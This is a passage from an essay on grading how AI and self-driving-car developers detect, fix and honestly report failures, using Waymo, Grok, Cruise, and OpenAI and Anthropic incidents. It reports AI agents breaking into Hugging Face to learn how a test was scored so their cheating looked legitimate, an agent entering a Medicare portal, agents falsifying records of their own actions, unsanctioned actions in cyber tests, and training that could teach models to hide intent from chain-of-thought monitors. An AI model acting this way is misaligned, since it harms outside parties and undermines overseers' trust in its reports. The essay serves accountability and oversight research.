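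NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo vehicle driving around a stopped school bus. Waymo finished updating the software on every affected vehicle on 17 November, about three weeks before it filed the recall report on 10 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall in early December, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

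The school district in Austin, Texas, had already reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year. Five came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. In January 2026, Austin had more incidents on the 12th and 14th, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of transport accidents, began its own investigation.

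On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo's fix for school-bus violations was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no school-bus citations since March.

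Neither statement shows whether the fix helped. Suppose Waymo's cars had illegally passed 10 buses in the three school months before the update and 15 in the nine school months after it. Most incidents would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have halved, and the rate per mile would have fallen further if Waymo was driving more. The public can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA has kept the total hidden, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. Waymo's figure is no better, because a citation requires a police officer to learn of the violation and decide to issue one, and the schools were closed for much of the summer.

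The record does show that the failure continued after Waymo had declared it fixed. A remedy that only halves a dangerous behavior is an improvement but not yet a corrective action. The update had reached every car, so the later incidents can't be explained by cars that hadn't received it.

Some software fixes seem to work. In June 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into power steering failures in 2023 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars because complaints had clearly fallen after a software update, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面新闻's *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026). Complaints are an imperfect measure, but a driver whose power steering fails is likely to notice, so fewer complaints probably mean fewer failures. NHTSA said it would keep monitoring.

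A developer can also avoid claiming too early that it has fixed a failure. When Waymo recalled vehicles in 2026 because they might drive into standing water on faster roads, it restricted their operation in bad weather, updated their maps, and called this an interim remedy. The final remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. If a car had driven into a flood the next day, a grader would have counted it as a failure of containment rather than a recurrence, because Waymo hadn't yet claimed to have fixed the cause.

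### Close variants left open

Some fixes stop the exact failure reported but not a slightly different one. The best evidence comes from software security. In June 2022, Maddie Stone of Google's Project Zero reviewed 18 flaws that attackers had exploited so far that year before a patch was available. At least nine were variants of flaws that the makers had already patched, and four were variants of flaws exploited only the year before. Stone later found that 17 of the 41 flaws for all of 2022, just over 40%, were variants of earlier ones.

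Stone described two ways this happens. In some cases the maker blocked the path that the reported attack took but didn't remove the underlying error, so attackers reached it by another path. In others the maker fixed the flaw properly but later undid the fix by accident. For example, developers of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, fixed a flaw in 2013. They reintroduced it in 2016 while reorganizing the code, and attackers were using it in 2022.

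Failures still come back after a fix. In July 2025 Microsoft patched two flaws in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within an organization. Less than two weeks later, attackers were exploiting variants of both, and Microsoft had to issue emergency updates, which it described as more robust than the original patches.

Stone's sample consists of flaws that attackers used, so the figures don't show that half of all patches fail. Attackers also have good reason to look near old flaws, because they can learn from a patch what to study. Makers patch thousands of flaws a year, and if 17 of them led to an exploited variant, the failure rate per patch would be tiny. But attackers thought the failures that returned were worth exploiting, so those failures did far more damage than an average flaw. A grader needs to know both how often a developer's fixes leave a variant open and how much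 harm the variants do.

AI developers face a harder version of this problem. A software flaw usually sits in particular lines of code, so an engineer can at least search for similar lines. A chatbot's failures depend on what people write to it, and there are endless ways to write the same thing. For example, a developer might try to fix the chatbot that gave adult doses of a painkiller for small children by filtering for the word "child", but the filter would miss a father who asks about "my little one, 14 kilos". The variant can also be in the software around the model, as when agents got around OpenAI's July 2026 fix within days by a different route.

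Fixes in AI can also be undone, as the one in WebKit was. A new model comes from a new training run, and whatever corrected the old model may be missing from that run or may not work as well. So a developer should keep a test for every failure it has fixed and run all of these tests on every new model. Software engineers call them regression tests.

### Organizations that repeat a mistake

A company can also fix every instance of a mistake it knows about and keep producing new instances. The clearest example among AI developers concerns the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. Developers and outside evaluators read this reasoning to check whether a model intends to cheat or cause harm. For this check to work, the process that assigns rewards in training should not see the reasoning. If a model loses reward for writing "I'll fake the test result", it might learn not to fake results,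 or it might learn to fake them without writing that it will.

Anthropic has let this happen several times. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an AI safety research group lists three cases:

| Models | Reasoning exposed | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Extent not given | Anthropic had not decided clearly whether to avoid it |
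| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples, near the end of training | A technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of training episodes | A separate technical error, unnoticed through several models |

Redwood Research argues that once Anthropic had noticed the smaller error in Opus 4.6, it should have changed its process so that reasoning could not leak into the rewards again by any route. The group admits that it is speculating about Anthropic's internal arrangements, but suggests that one person could have found the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught most such errors before training.

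The arithmetic supports the first estimate. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that 100 random episodes include none of them is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000, so an inspector who knew what to look for would almost certainly have found the error. The smaller error affects only 0.01% of samples. Checking 100 at random would miss it 99% of the time, so a developer would need an automatic test. Redwood Research proposes changing only the reasoning in a sample of training records and checking whether the reward changes.

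In Anthropic's defense, it disclosed the errors itself, and Redwood Research praises it for that. Anthropic also said the larger error affected only three kinds of training task: operating a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. If the reward for those tasks depended only on whether the model finished the job, access to the model's reasoning would have made no difference. But an AI grader that reads the whole record could easily mark a model down for saying it means to cheat, even if nobody told the grader to do so.

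Redwood Research also concedes that Anthropic wasn't relying much on the chain of thought in its risk report, and so had not made protecting it a top priority. It doesn't consider these errors typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic's limited reliance on the chain of thought became a weaker defense in July 2026, when the company's first explanation of its cybersecurity incidents relied heavily on its models' chains of thought. Anthropic later had to withdraw that explanation, though there is no evidence that the training errors were to blame.

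#### OpenAI finds the same error

The same critique praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the rewards. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when graders could see this reasoning, ran it on past training runs, and found that it had made the same mistake. The affected graders had scored at most about 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

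For a while, OpenAI had a better reputation than Anthropic on this point, partly because nobody had searched OpenAI's training runs thoroughly. Like a failure count, a recurrence count can be low because nobody has looked hard enough.

OpenAI concluded that the error probably had no substantial effect. Its graders gave much the same rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning. A score for how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got the same score, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking this way.

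The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed, writing that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. The remaining concern was about rare effects. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader punished only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning it, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would change noticeably. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that training had suppressed worrying statements of this kind. The reviewer added that developers train some models partly on the output of earlier ones, so a later model could inherit the habit even after the developer had fixed the rewards.

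OpenAI's detection system is the better kind of remedy because it looks for any exposure of the reasoning, not only the bug that engineers found. To test the system, a grader could ask OpenAI to deliberately expose the reasoning in a few small training runs, without telling the team that operates it, and see how many of those runs the system catches.

#### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes a chatbot called Grok, which also replies to people in public on the social network X. Grok had four well-known failures in about a year, and xAI or X commented on each.

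| Date | What happened | The company's explanation | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation | An employee changed the instructions without asking anyone | Reversed the change |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | Someone made an unauthorized change that bypassed the review process | Published its instructions, and promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring |
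| July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks | A software update brought in old instructions that led Grok to echo extremist posts | Removed the old code and restructured the system |
| January 2026 | Grok edited photos of real people, including children, to sexualize them | X said that users who asked for illegal images would face consequences, and gave no technical cause | Limited image editing to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes |

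The failure in May was clearly a recurrence, the second time in three months that someone had changed Grok's instructions without approval. After the first time, xAI seems to have fixed the instructions but not the process that let one person change them.

The July failure is less clear. xAI did not call the July update unauthorized, so its new approval rules may have worked as intended but been irrelevant to this failure. It also investigated more thoroughly than before, running experiments to find which instructions had caused the behavior. But the faulty update was active for about 16 hours, even though xAI had promised a monitoring team in May. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called it reckless of xAI to release its next model, Grok 4, that same week without publishing any safety testing. Marks works for a competitor, but his complaint fits the pattern of xAI's fixes. Each addressed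 the latest way a bad change had reached the public, and none clearly established that somebody would test changes for bad behavior before release.

### Measuring recurrence

A recurrence rate can be defined as follows:

recurrence rate = fixes whose failure returned within a set period ÷ all fixes at least that old

Suppose the period is six months. A developer has declared 30 failures fixed, 20 of them at least six months ago, and four of those 20 returned within six months. Its recurrence rate is 20%. Dividing by all 30 would give 13%, but ten of those fixes are less than six months old, so those failures could still return within the period.

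Small numbers are less of a problem here than they were for failure counts, if the difference is large. In the example at the start, two of Developer A's forty failures recurred (5%), as did three of Developer B's five (60%). With only five fixes, B's true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But if the two developers were equally good at repairs, B would have three or more of the five recurrences by chance less than one time in 100. The grader can therefore be fairly sure that B is worse, without knowing by how much.

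#### What counts as the same failure

The harder problem is that the rate depends on how widely one defines "the same failure". Grok's record gives three different answers.

| Definition of the failure | Episodes that count | Recurrences |
|---|---|---|
| An employee changes Grok's instructions without approval | February and May 2025 | 1 |
| A change to Grok's instructions distorts what it says about politics | February, May and July 2025 | 2 |
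| Grok does something in public that the company then has to stop | All four | 3 |

No two failures are identical in every detail, so under a narrow enough definition no failure ever recurs, while under a broad enough one almost every failure is a recurrence. Waymo could argue that a car that never slowed for a school bus had a different fault from one that stopped and then moved off, but a parent watching from the pavement would not see the difference.

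A grader can avoid much of this argument by having the developer write down, when it declares a fix, what it claims to have fixed. "Claude's reasoning no longer reaches this reward function" is an easy promise to keep and should earn little credit. "No reward function has access to Claude's reasoning" should earn much more, and any later exposure would count against the developer. The grader should also set a minimum promise, based on the harm rather than the mechanism, so that a developer can't protect itself by promising almost nothing. For Waymo, the minimum would be that its cars don't illegally pass stopped school buses, whatever the reason.

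#### Testing with questions the developer hasn't seen

The same issue arises when a grader tests a fix. If engineers retrained the painkiller chatbot on 200 questions about children's doses, asking those 200 questions again would show only that the chatbot had learned them. It might get all of them right and still give a wrong dose when a parent asks about cough syrup, writes in Spanish, or mentioned the child's age twenty messages earlier.

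The test has to use variants of the original questions that the developer hasn't seen. The grader could write some that change only the wording, some that ask about a different medicine, and some that place the question in a longer conversation, then report the results separately. If the chatbot fails 0% of the original questions, 1% of the reworded ones and 6% of those about other medicines, the fix works, but less well for other medicines. The grader has to keep the questions secret and replace any it shows to the developer, since the developer could otherwise train on them before the next test.

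#### How much a clean test proves

Even a perfect result on a good test doesn't rule out further failures. Suppose the repaired chatbot answers 300 unseen questions without a wrong dose. A chatbot that still failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99^300), so by the usual standard of 95% confidence, a failure rate of up to about 1% remains possible. After *n* tests without a failure, this upper limit is about 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

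A rate of 1% sounds low, but not when a product has 10 million uses a day.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. They are calculated as if all 10 million uses were of the kind the grader tested. If only one conversation in a thousand is about a child's medicine, the upper limit after 300 clean tests is 100 wrong doses a day, not 100,000.

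The test can still show that the fix helped. If the chatbot used to give a wrong dose in 4% of answers, an unrepaired version would be expected to make about 12 mistakes in 300 questions, and its chance of making none would be about 5 in a million. Showing that a failure has become rarer takes far fewer tests than showing that it is gone.

The rule of three also requires the tests to be independent and to resemble what users do. A grader may learn little more from three hundred rewordings of one question than from ten, because a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the rest. A developer that reports thousands of tests without a failure should therefore explain how much the tests differed.

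Nobody can write three million good test questions by hand, so for very rare failures a developer has to watch real use. Suppose the repaired chatbot still fails once in every million relevant uses, and there are 10 million such uses a day. A monitor that catches half of the ten daily failures would probably find several on the first day, while a test of 300 questions would almost certainly find none. But the monitor finds each failure only after it has reached a user. That's acceptable if the chatbot mentions goblins too often, but if it gives wrong doses, the developer should keep the filter that sends parents to a pharmacist until it has much better evidence than 300 correct answers.

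## Whether the developer told the truth about it

Graders usually have to start from the developer's account of when it noticed a failure, what caused the failure and whether it came back. If that account is false or leaves out something important, the grades for speed, cause and recurrence will be wrong.

A grader can check six questions separately: whether the developer spoke promptly, whether its statements were accurate, whether they were complete, whether it corrected them when it learned more, whether it told the people affected, and whether it let outsiders verify its account. A single question about honesty would be too broad to grade, because a company can announce a failure quickly but be slow to tell the people it harmed.

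### Hard cases for each question

Prompt disclosure often conflicts with accuracy. Anthropic had to correct both the number of incidents and the explanation in its July 2026 account of its cybersecurity tests. It had searched with an AI agent partly to disclose quickly. If a grader penalized such errors heavily, developers would learn to say nothing until they were certain, which could take months. It would be fairer to judge accuracy by what the developer knew when it spoke and how confident it claimed to be. A provisional statement that turns out to be wrong is an honest mistake, unless the company's engineers had already disproved it, in which case it is a deception.

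Sometimes a grader can't yet tell whether a developer's account is accurate. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server, a claim forensic investigators were still checking in late September. Both sides said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. A grader should leave this mark blank until the forensic results are public, because a middle mark would be wrong whichever side is right.

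An accurate statement can still mislead. Suppose the developer of the painkiller chatbot announces that it gave a wrong dose in 0.004% of conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is about a child's medicine and the chatbot gets 4% of those wrong, the announcement is true. But it omits the 4% error rate, which a parent would want to know. To test for completeness, the grader can ask whether the omitted fact would have changed what a user or regulator did next.

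Corrections are hard to grade when the developer had little choice. Anthropic found the incident it had missed while preparing transcripts for METR, which might have found it anyway. Anthropic still deserves credit because it published the new total, explained why the first search had failed, and notified everyone affected. A developer that silently edited its old web page would deserve much less credit. But the grader should record that the correction came from preparing for an outside review, since a developer with no such review might never have looked again.

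Telling the people affected is a separate duty from telling the public. The agent entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing older activity after the Hugging Face incident. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, and said Altman did not mention the Medicare access.

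The press widely reported a delay of 84 days. About 58 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the incident and count against its detection, while the other 26 or so count against its honesty. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 26 August, while Australia still knew nothing about its own incident, OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Government staff read the email on 11 September but did not contact OpenAI for details until the 22nd, and that delay shouldn't affect OpenAI's grade.

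The last question is whether outsiders could verify the account. This is hard to answer when a developer lets investigators in but decides what they may look at, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

The clearest precedent for an accurate but incomplete report comes from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

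Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA, and did so promptly. But its first two written reports left out that the car had dragged the woman. Much of what they included was true. A human driver had hit her first, and the Cruise car had braked. But anyone reading the reports would have thought the car had been unlucky, when it had made her injuries worse by moving again.

Cruise staff also briefed officials by video call the day after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that the staff tried to play footage showing the dragging but had internet trouble, and that they never mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by then. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. However, Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it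 had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. A grader could give Cruise a failing mark for completeness without deciding what anyone intended.

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It judged the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video.

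Federal agencies later penalized Cruise for the concealment. Under a September 2024 consent order (a settlement in which a company accepts a regulator's terms), Cruise paid NHTSA $1.5 million and agreed to at least two years of extra reporting. In November 2024, it reached a deferred prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice, under which prosecutors would drop the criminal charge if Cruise complied with the terms for three years.

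| Consequence for Cruise | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Software recall of 950 cars, November 2023 | The crash |
| Payment to the injured woman, $8–12 million according to press reports | The crash |
| Loss of California driverless permits, October 2023 | Both |
| $112,500 penalty from California's utilities regulator, 2024 | The concealment |
| $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA, September 2024 | The concealment |
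| $500,000 criminal fine, November 2024 | The concealment |

All three fines were for what Cruise left out, and they came to about $2.1 million, much less than the reported payment to the woman. The loss of trust probably cost Cruise far more than either. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and cut about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it cited cost and competition.

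Cruise fixed the fault with an ordinary software change that would keep a car where it was after a similar crash, and it announced the recall about five weeks after the woman was hurt. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first day, it would still have faced a serious safety investigation, but it could have offered a fix and would not have had to explain a false report.

The case shows what a regulator can do when it has required a specific report and can prove that the report left out a fact. One case can't show that concealment usually leaves a company worse off than candor would, because a company that conceals something successfully never appears in the record.

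### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, one day after finding the evidence, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That was prompt, but Hugging Face had already disclosed an attack by unknown AI agents and contacted the FBI, so OpenAI had little reason to expect the matter to be dropped.

The announcement gave only an outline, and people soon asked for more. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for "far more details" so that others could learn from the incident (Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a competitor, wanted a detailed transcript and asked whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to explore. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters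 the company was still investigating, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date.

This was a reasonable answer three days after the announcement. The report came out on 26 August and included OpenAI's admission that it could have responded to earlier signals. A company that only wanted to protect its reputation would probably have left that out.

OpenAI's report also had gaps, which Forlini listed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents and did not respond when she asked about it. The report included none of the agents' messages to each other, although OpenAI staff had shown some at a security conference three weeks earlier. Its 37 pages were nearly all text, whereas Hugging Face's own report, first released on 29 July, contained code and evidence from its systems.

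The missing prompt seems the most serious of these omissions. If the prompt forbade outside access, the agents disobeyed, but if it only urged them to solve the task, more of the fault lies with whoever wrote it. There may be good security reasons for leaving out code, but it's harder to see any for withholding the entire prompt.

#### What the outside reviewers could see

On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation, which OpenAI had invited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the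 agents had shared.

OpenAI agreed to seven questions and set the review period, officially 26 June to 13 July. Virtually all the transcripts, however, were from 7 July or later. The questions covered how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated, but not earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers therefore did not judge OpenAI's decision to let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, which is the most important decision for grading its response.

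METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the reviewers first arrived. According to The Decoder, companies would systematically log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table compares the proposal with what happened in August.

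| What METR proposed in July | What the August reviewers could do |
|---|---|
| Establish how the agents' reasoning developed | Yes, mainly for 7–13 July |
| Find out whether agents colluded or deceived people | Yes, for the same period |
| Ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances | Outside the agreed questions |
| Trace the behavior to particular training runs | Outside the agreed questions |
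| Judge whether the planned repairs address the cause | Outside the agreed questions |
| Run every model involved | Not the unreleased model that led the attack |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, a large but incomplete set |
| Interview staff | Staff answered questions |

OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the unreleased model either, because the company had deactivated it after the incident. That may have been a sensible containment step, but it also prevented anyone from rerunning the model, the main cause of the incident, under different conditions.

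The reviewers also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale. A developer could therefore hand over every transcript in good faith and still pass on false information.

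OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the basic scope and terms. For example, it limited the published report to thirty raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

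#### Whether the access was worth having

If the developer under investigation chooses the dates, agrees on the questions with the investigators and can redact the result, the investigation is not independent in the way an NTSB crash investigation is. A reader who saw only the headline that "independent researchers" had examined the incident could reasonably feel misled.

However, the reviewers changed the public account of the agents' motive. The Decoder, summarizing OpenAI's early disclosure, had written that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a test. The reviewers found that the agents could already produce the answers, and seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. This matters for prevention because a developer that believed the original account might just protect the answers better,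 which would still leave agents like these with a reason to attack.

OpenAI also invited the reviewers back twice, the second time to give them more transcripts after they had pointed out gaps. One of the three was Greenblatt, who had publicly demanded answers a few days before he arrived. METR, which has an interest in being invited again, called the exercise an excellent precedent. That is still a fair description of giving reviewers raw records during an ongoing investigation, but not of letting the company decide what counts as part of the incident. A grader could give OpenAI most of the available credit for the transcripts and little for how it set the scope.

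The cooperation also continued. On 22 October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

### What Anthropic's public report left out

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In October, METR's reviewers assessed that claim after reading only the internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident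 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since a detailed description of how a monitor fails could help someone evade it. But withholding them gave the public too favorable an impression, and only people who had seen both versions could know this.

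A grader could ask such a reviewer, without learning any secrets, whether the withheld material makes the developer look better, worse or about the same. If the answer is "worse" year after year, the developer is probably choosing what to withhold partly for its own benefit. If the answer is sometimes "better", security is a more believable explanation.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. Still, such a right can influence what reviewers write even if the company never uses it, because they know about it from the start.

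By November, access had improved. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data as well as the internal report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers can trust such mixed findings more when the reviewer is free to say where text was redacted.

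### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

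The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public record doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may well have had a legitimate rule against sharing certain information, and a safety researcher can break such a rule like anyone else. But if its staff were supposed to talk to METR, the company should be able to show that it told them clearly what they could share. A grader could ask for the written policy, evidence of how OpenAI had applied it to other employees, and confirmation of whether anyone outside the company had reviewed the decision. Without that information, the grader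 shouldn't treat the dismissals as proof of retaliation.

Three OpenAI employees lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, and the grade should account for the effect on their colleagues. An engineer who notices an omission in next year's incident report may remember what happened to them and say nothing. This could happen even if OpenAI's account of the dispute is entirely correct.

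### When candor looks worse than silence

Companies can also suffer for volunteering bad news. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* took these figures from the report and called the lapse the most serious thing in it.

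The criticism was fair, because eleven months is a long time to leave such a filter off. But a competitor with the same gap could have avoided the headline by not looking for the gap or not publishing what it found. A grader who read only the news would have marked Anthropic down and given the competitor a clean record.

Ignoring everything a developer discloses about itself would be no better, since a company could then escape blame for any failure by announcing it. A better approach is to measure disclosure using failures that came to light in some other way, such as through an outside test, a victim's complaint or a court case:

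concealment rate = failures the developer knew about and did not disclose ÷ failures it knew about that came to light from other sources

Suppose Developer A discloses ten serious failures and Developer B discloses two. Auditors then check a random sample of each company's records and find four serious failures in each that the company already knew about. A had disclosed all four, but B had disclosed only one. A's concealment rate in the sample is 0% and B's is 75%, although B looked five times as safe from the disclosures alone. Four cases per company are too few to estimate either rate precisely, but B's three known, undisclosed failures justify searching its records further.

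If a developer refuses to let anyone check, its concealment rate is unknown, and the grade should show that. The same should apply to a company that doesn't answer a grader's questions. Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index didn't answer.

A developer also gains less from staying silent when someone else holds the records. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Claude Mythos 5 and, on 4 August, published what went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. In nine of the institute's 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic could add its interpretation, but it couldn't have kept the incident secret.

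### Audits, staff and penalties

Outside audits, protected channels for employees, and penalties for false statements can all discourage concealment, but each works in different circumstances.

Auditors can compare a developer's public statements with its logs without anyone inside the company having to take a personal risk. But they can miss anything outside their scope, as the August review of OpenAI showed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for evaluators who work inside a company continuously, with the same access as employees. It notes that the Hugging Face incident arose well before the stage of development at which outsiders usually test a model. Apollo is becoming such an evaluator, so it would benefit from the change, but its point about timing is correct. An evaluator with permanent access could have seen the warning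 signs in May, without waiting for an invitation in July.

Giving outsiders that access creates more places from which a developer's secrets could be stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors who work inside a company for years may also become reluctant to criticize it.

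Employees can reveal facts that an auditor wouldn't think to ask about. At Cruise, any one of more than 100 people could have told NHTSA about the dragging. A protected channel makes this more likely by letting staff report to an authority without losing their jobs. California's SB 53 protects some employees of advanced AI developers who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority or to certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so employees still need their employer's permission to talk to one. An employee may misunderstand a problem or have a grudge, so a grader should treat a report as a reason to check the records, not as a finding.

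Penalties for false statements can deter lies, but they can also encourage silence, because a company that volunteers a description of an incident risks being punished for getting something wrong. Prosecutors could act against Cruise because it was required to file a report and filed a false one. For AI, penalties would work best when attached to compulsory reports with specific questions, such as "Did the system take any further action after the first harm?" Cruise could not have answered that truthfully without mentioning the dragging.

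The penalty also has to be larger when a developer is less likely to get caught. Suppose disclosing a failure would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, and concealment has a 10% chance of coming to light. A developer that cared only about money would conceal the failure unless the penalty was more than $200 million. At the same odds, the $2.1 million in fines from the Cruise case would deter it only if disclosure cost less than about $210,000. Regulators rarely impose penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars for an incomplete report. But if audits and protected employees raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty of just over $40 million would be enough.

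## Whether good repair should reduce the penalty

Suppose two developers have the same failure. One reports and repairs it, and the other hides it. Few people would object to punishing the second more harshly. It is less obvious that the first should pay less than the failure would normally cost it, whether in a fine, a lower grade or a lost contract. The argument for a reduction has four premises:

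1. Some failures are unavoidable, however careful the developer is.
2. A good response reveals competence, which predicts fewer failures later.
3. Punishing every recorded failure discourages developers from looking for failures and reporting them.
4. Credit for repair doesn't weaken a developer's reasons to prevent failures.

### Unavoidable failures

No developer can test every message that millions of users will send, so even a careful developer will have failures. Punishing it for those failures can't make it more careful, though it might make it release less.

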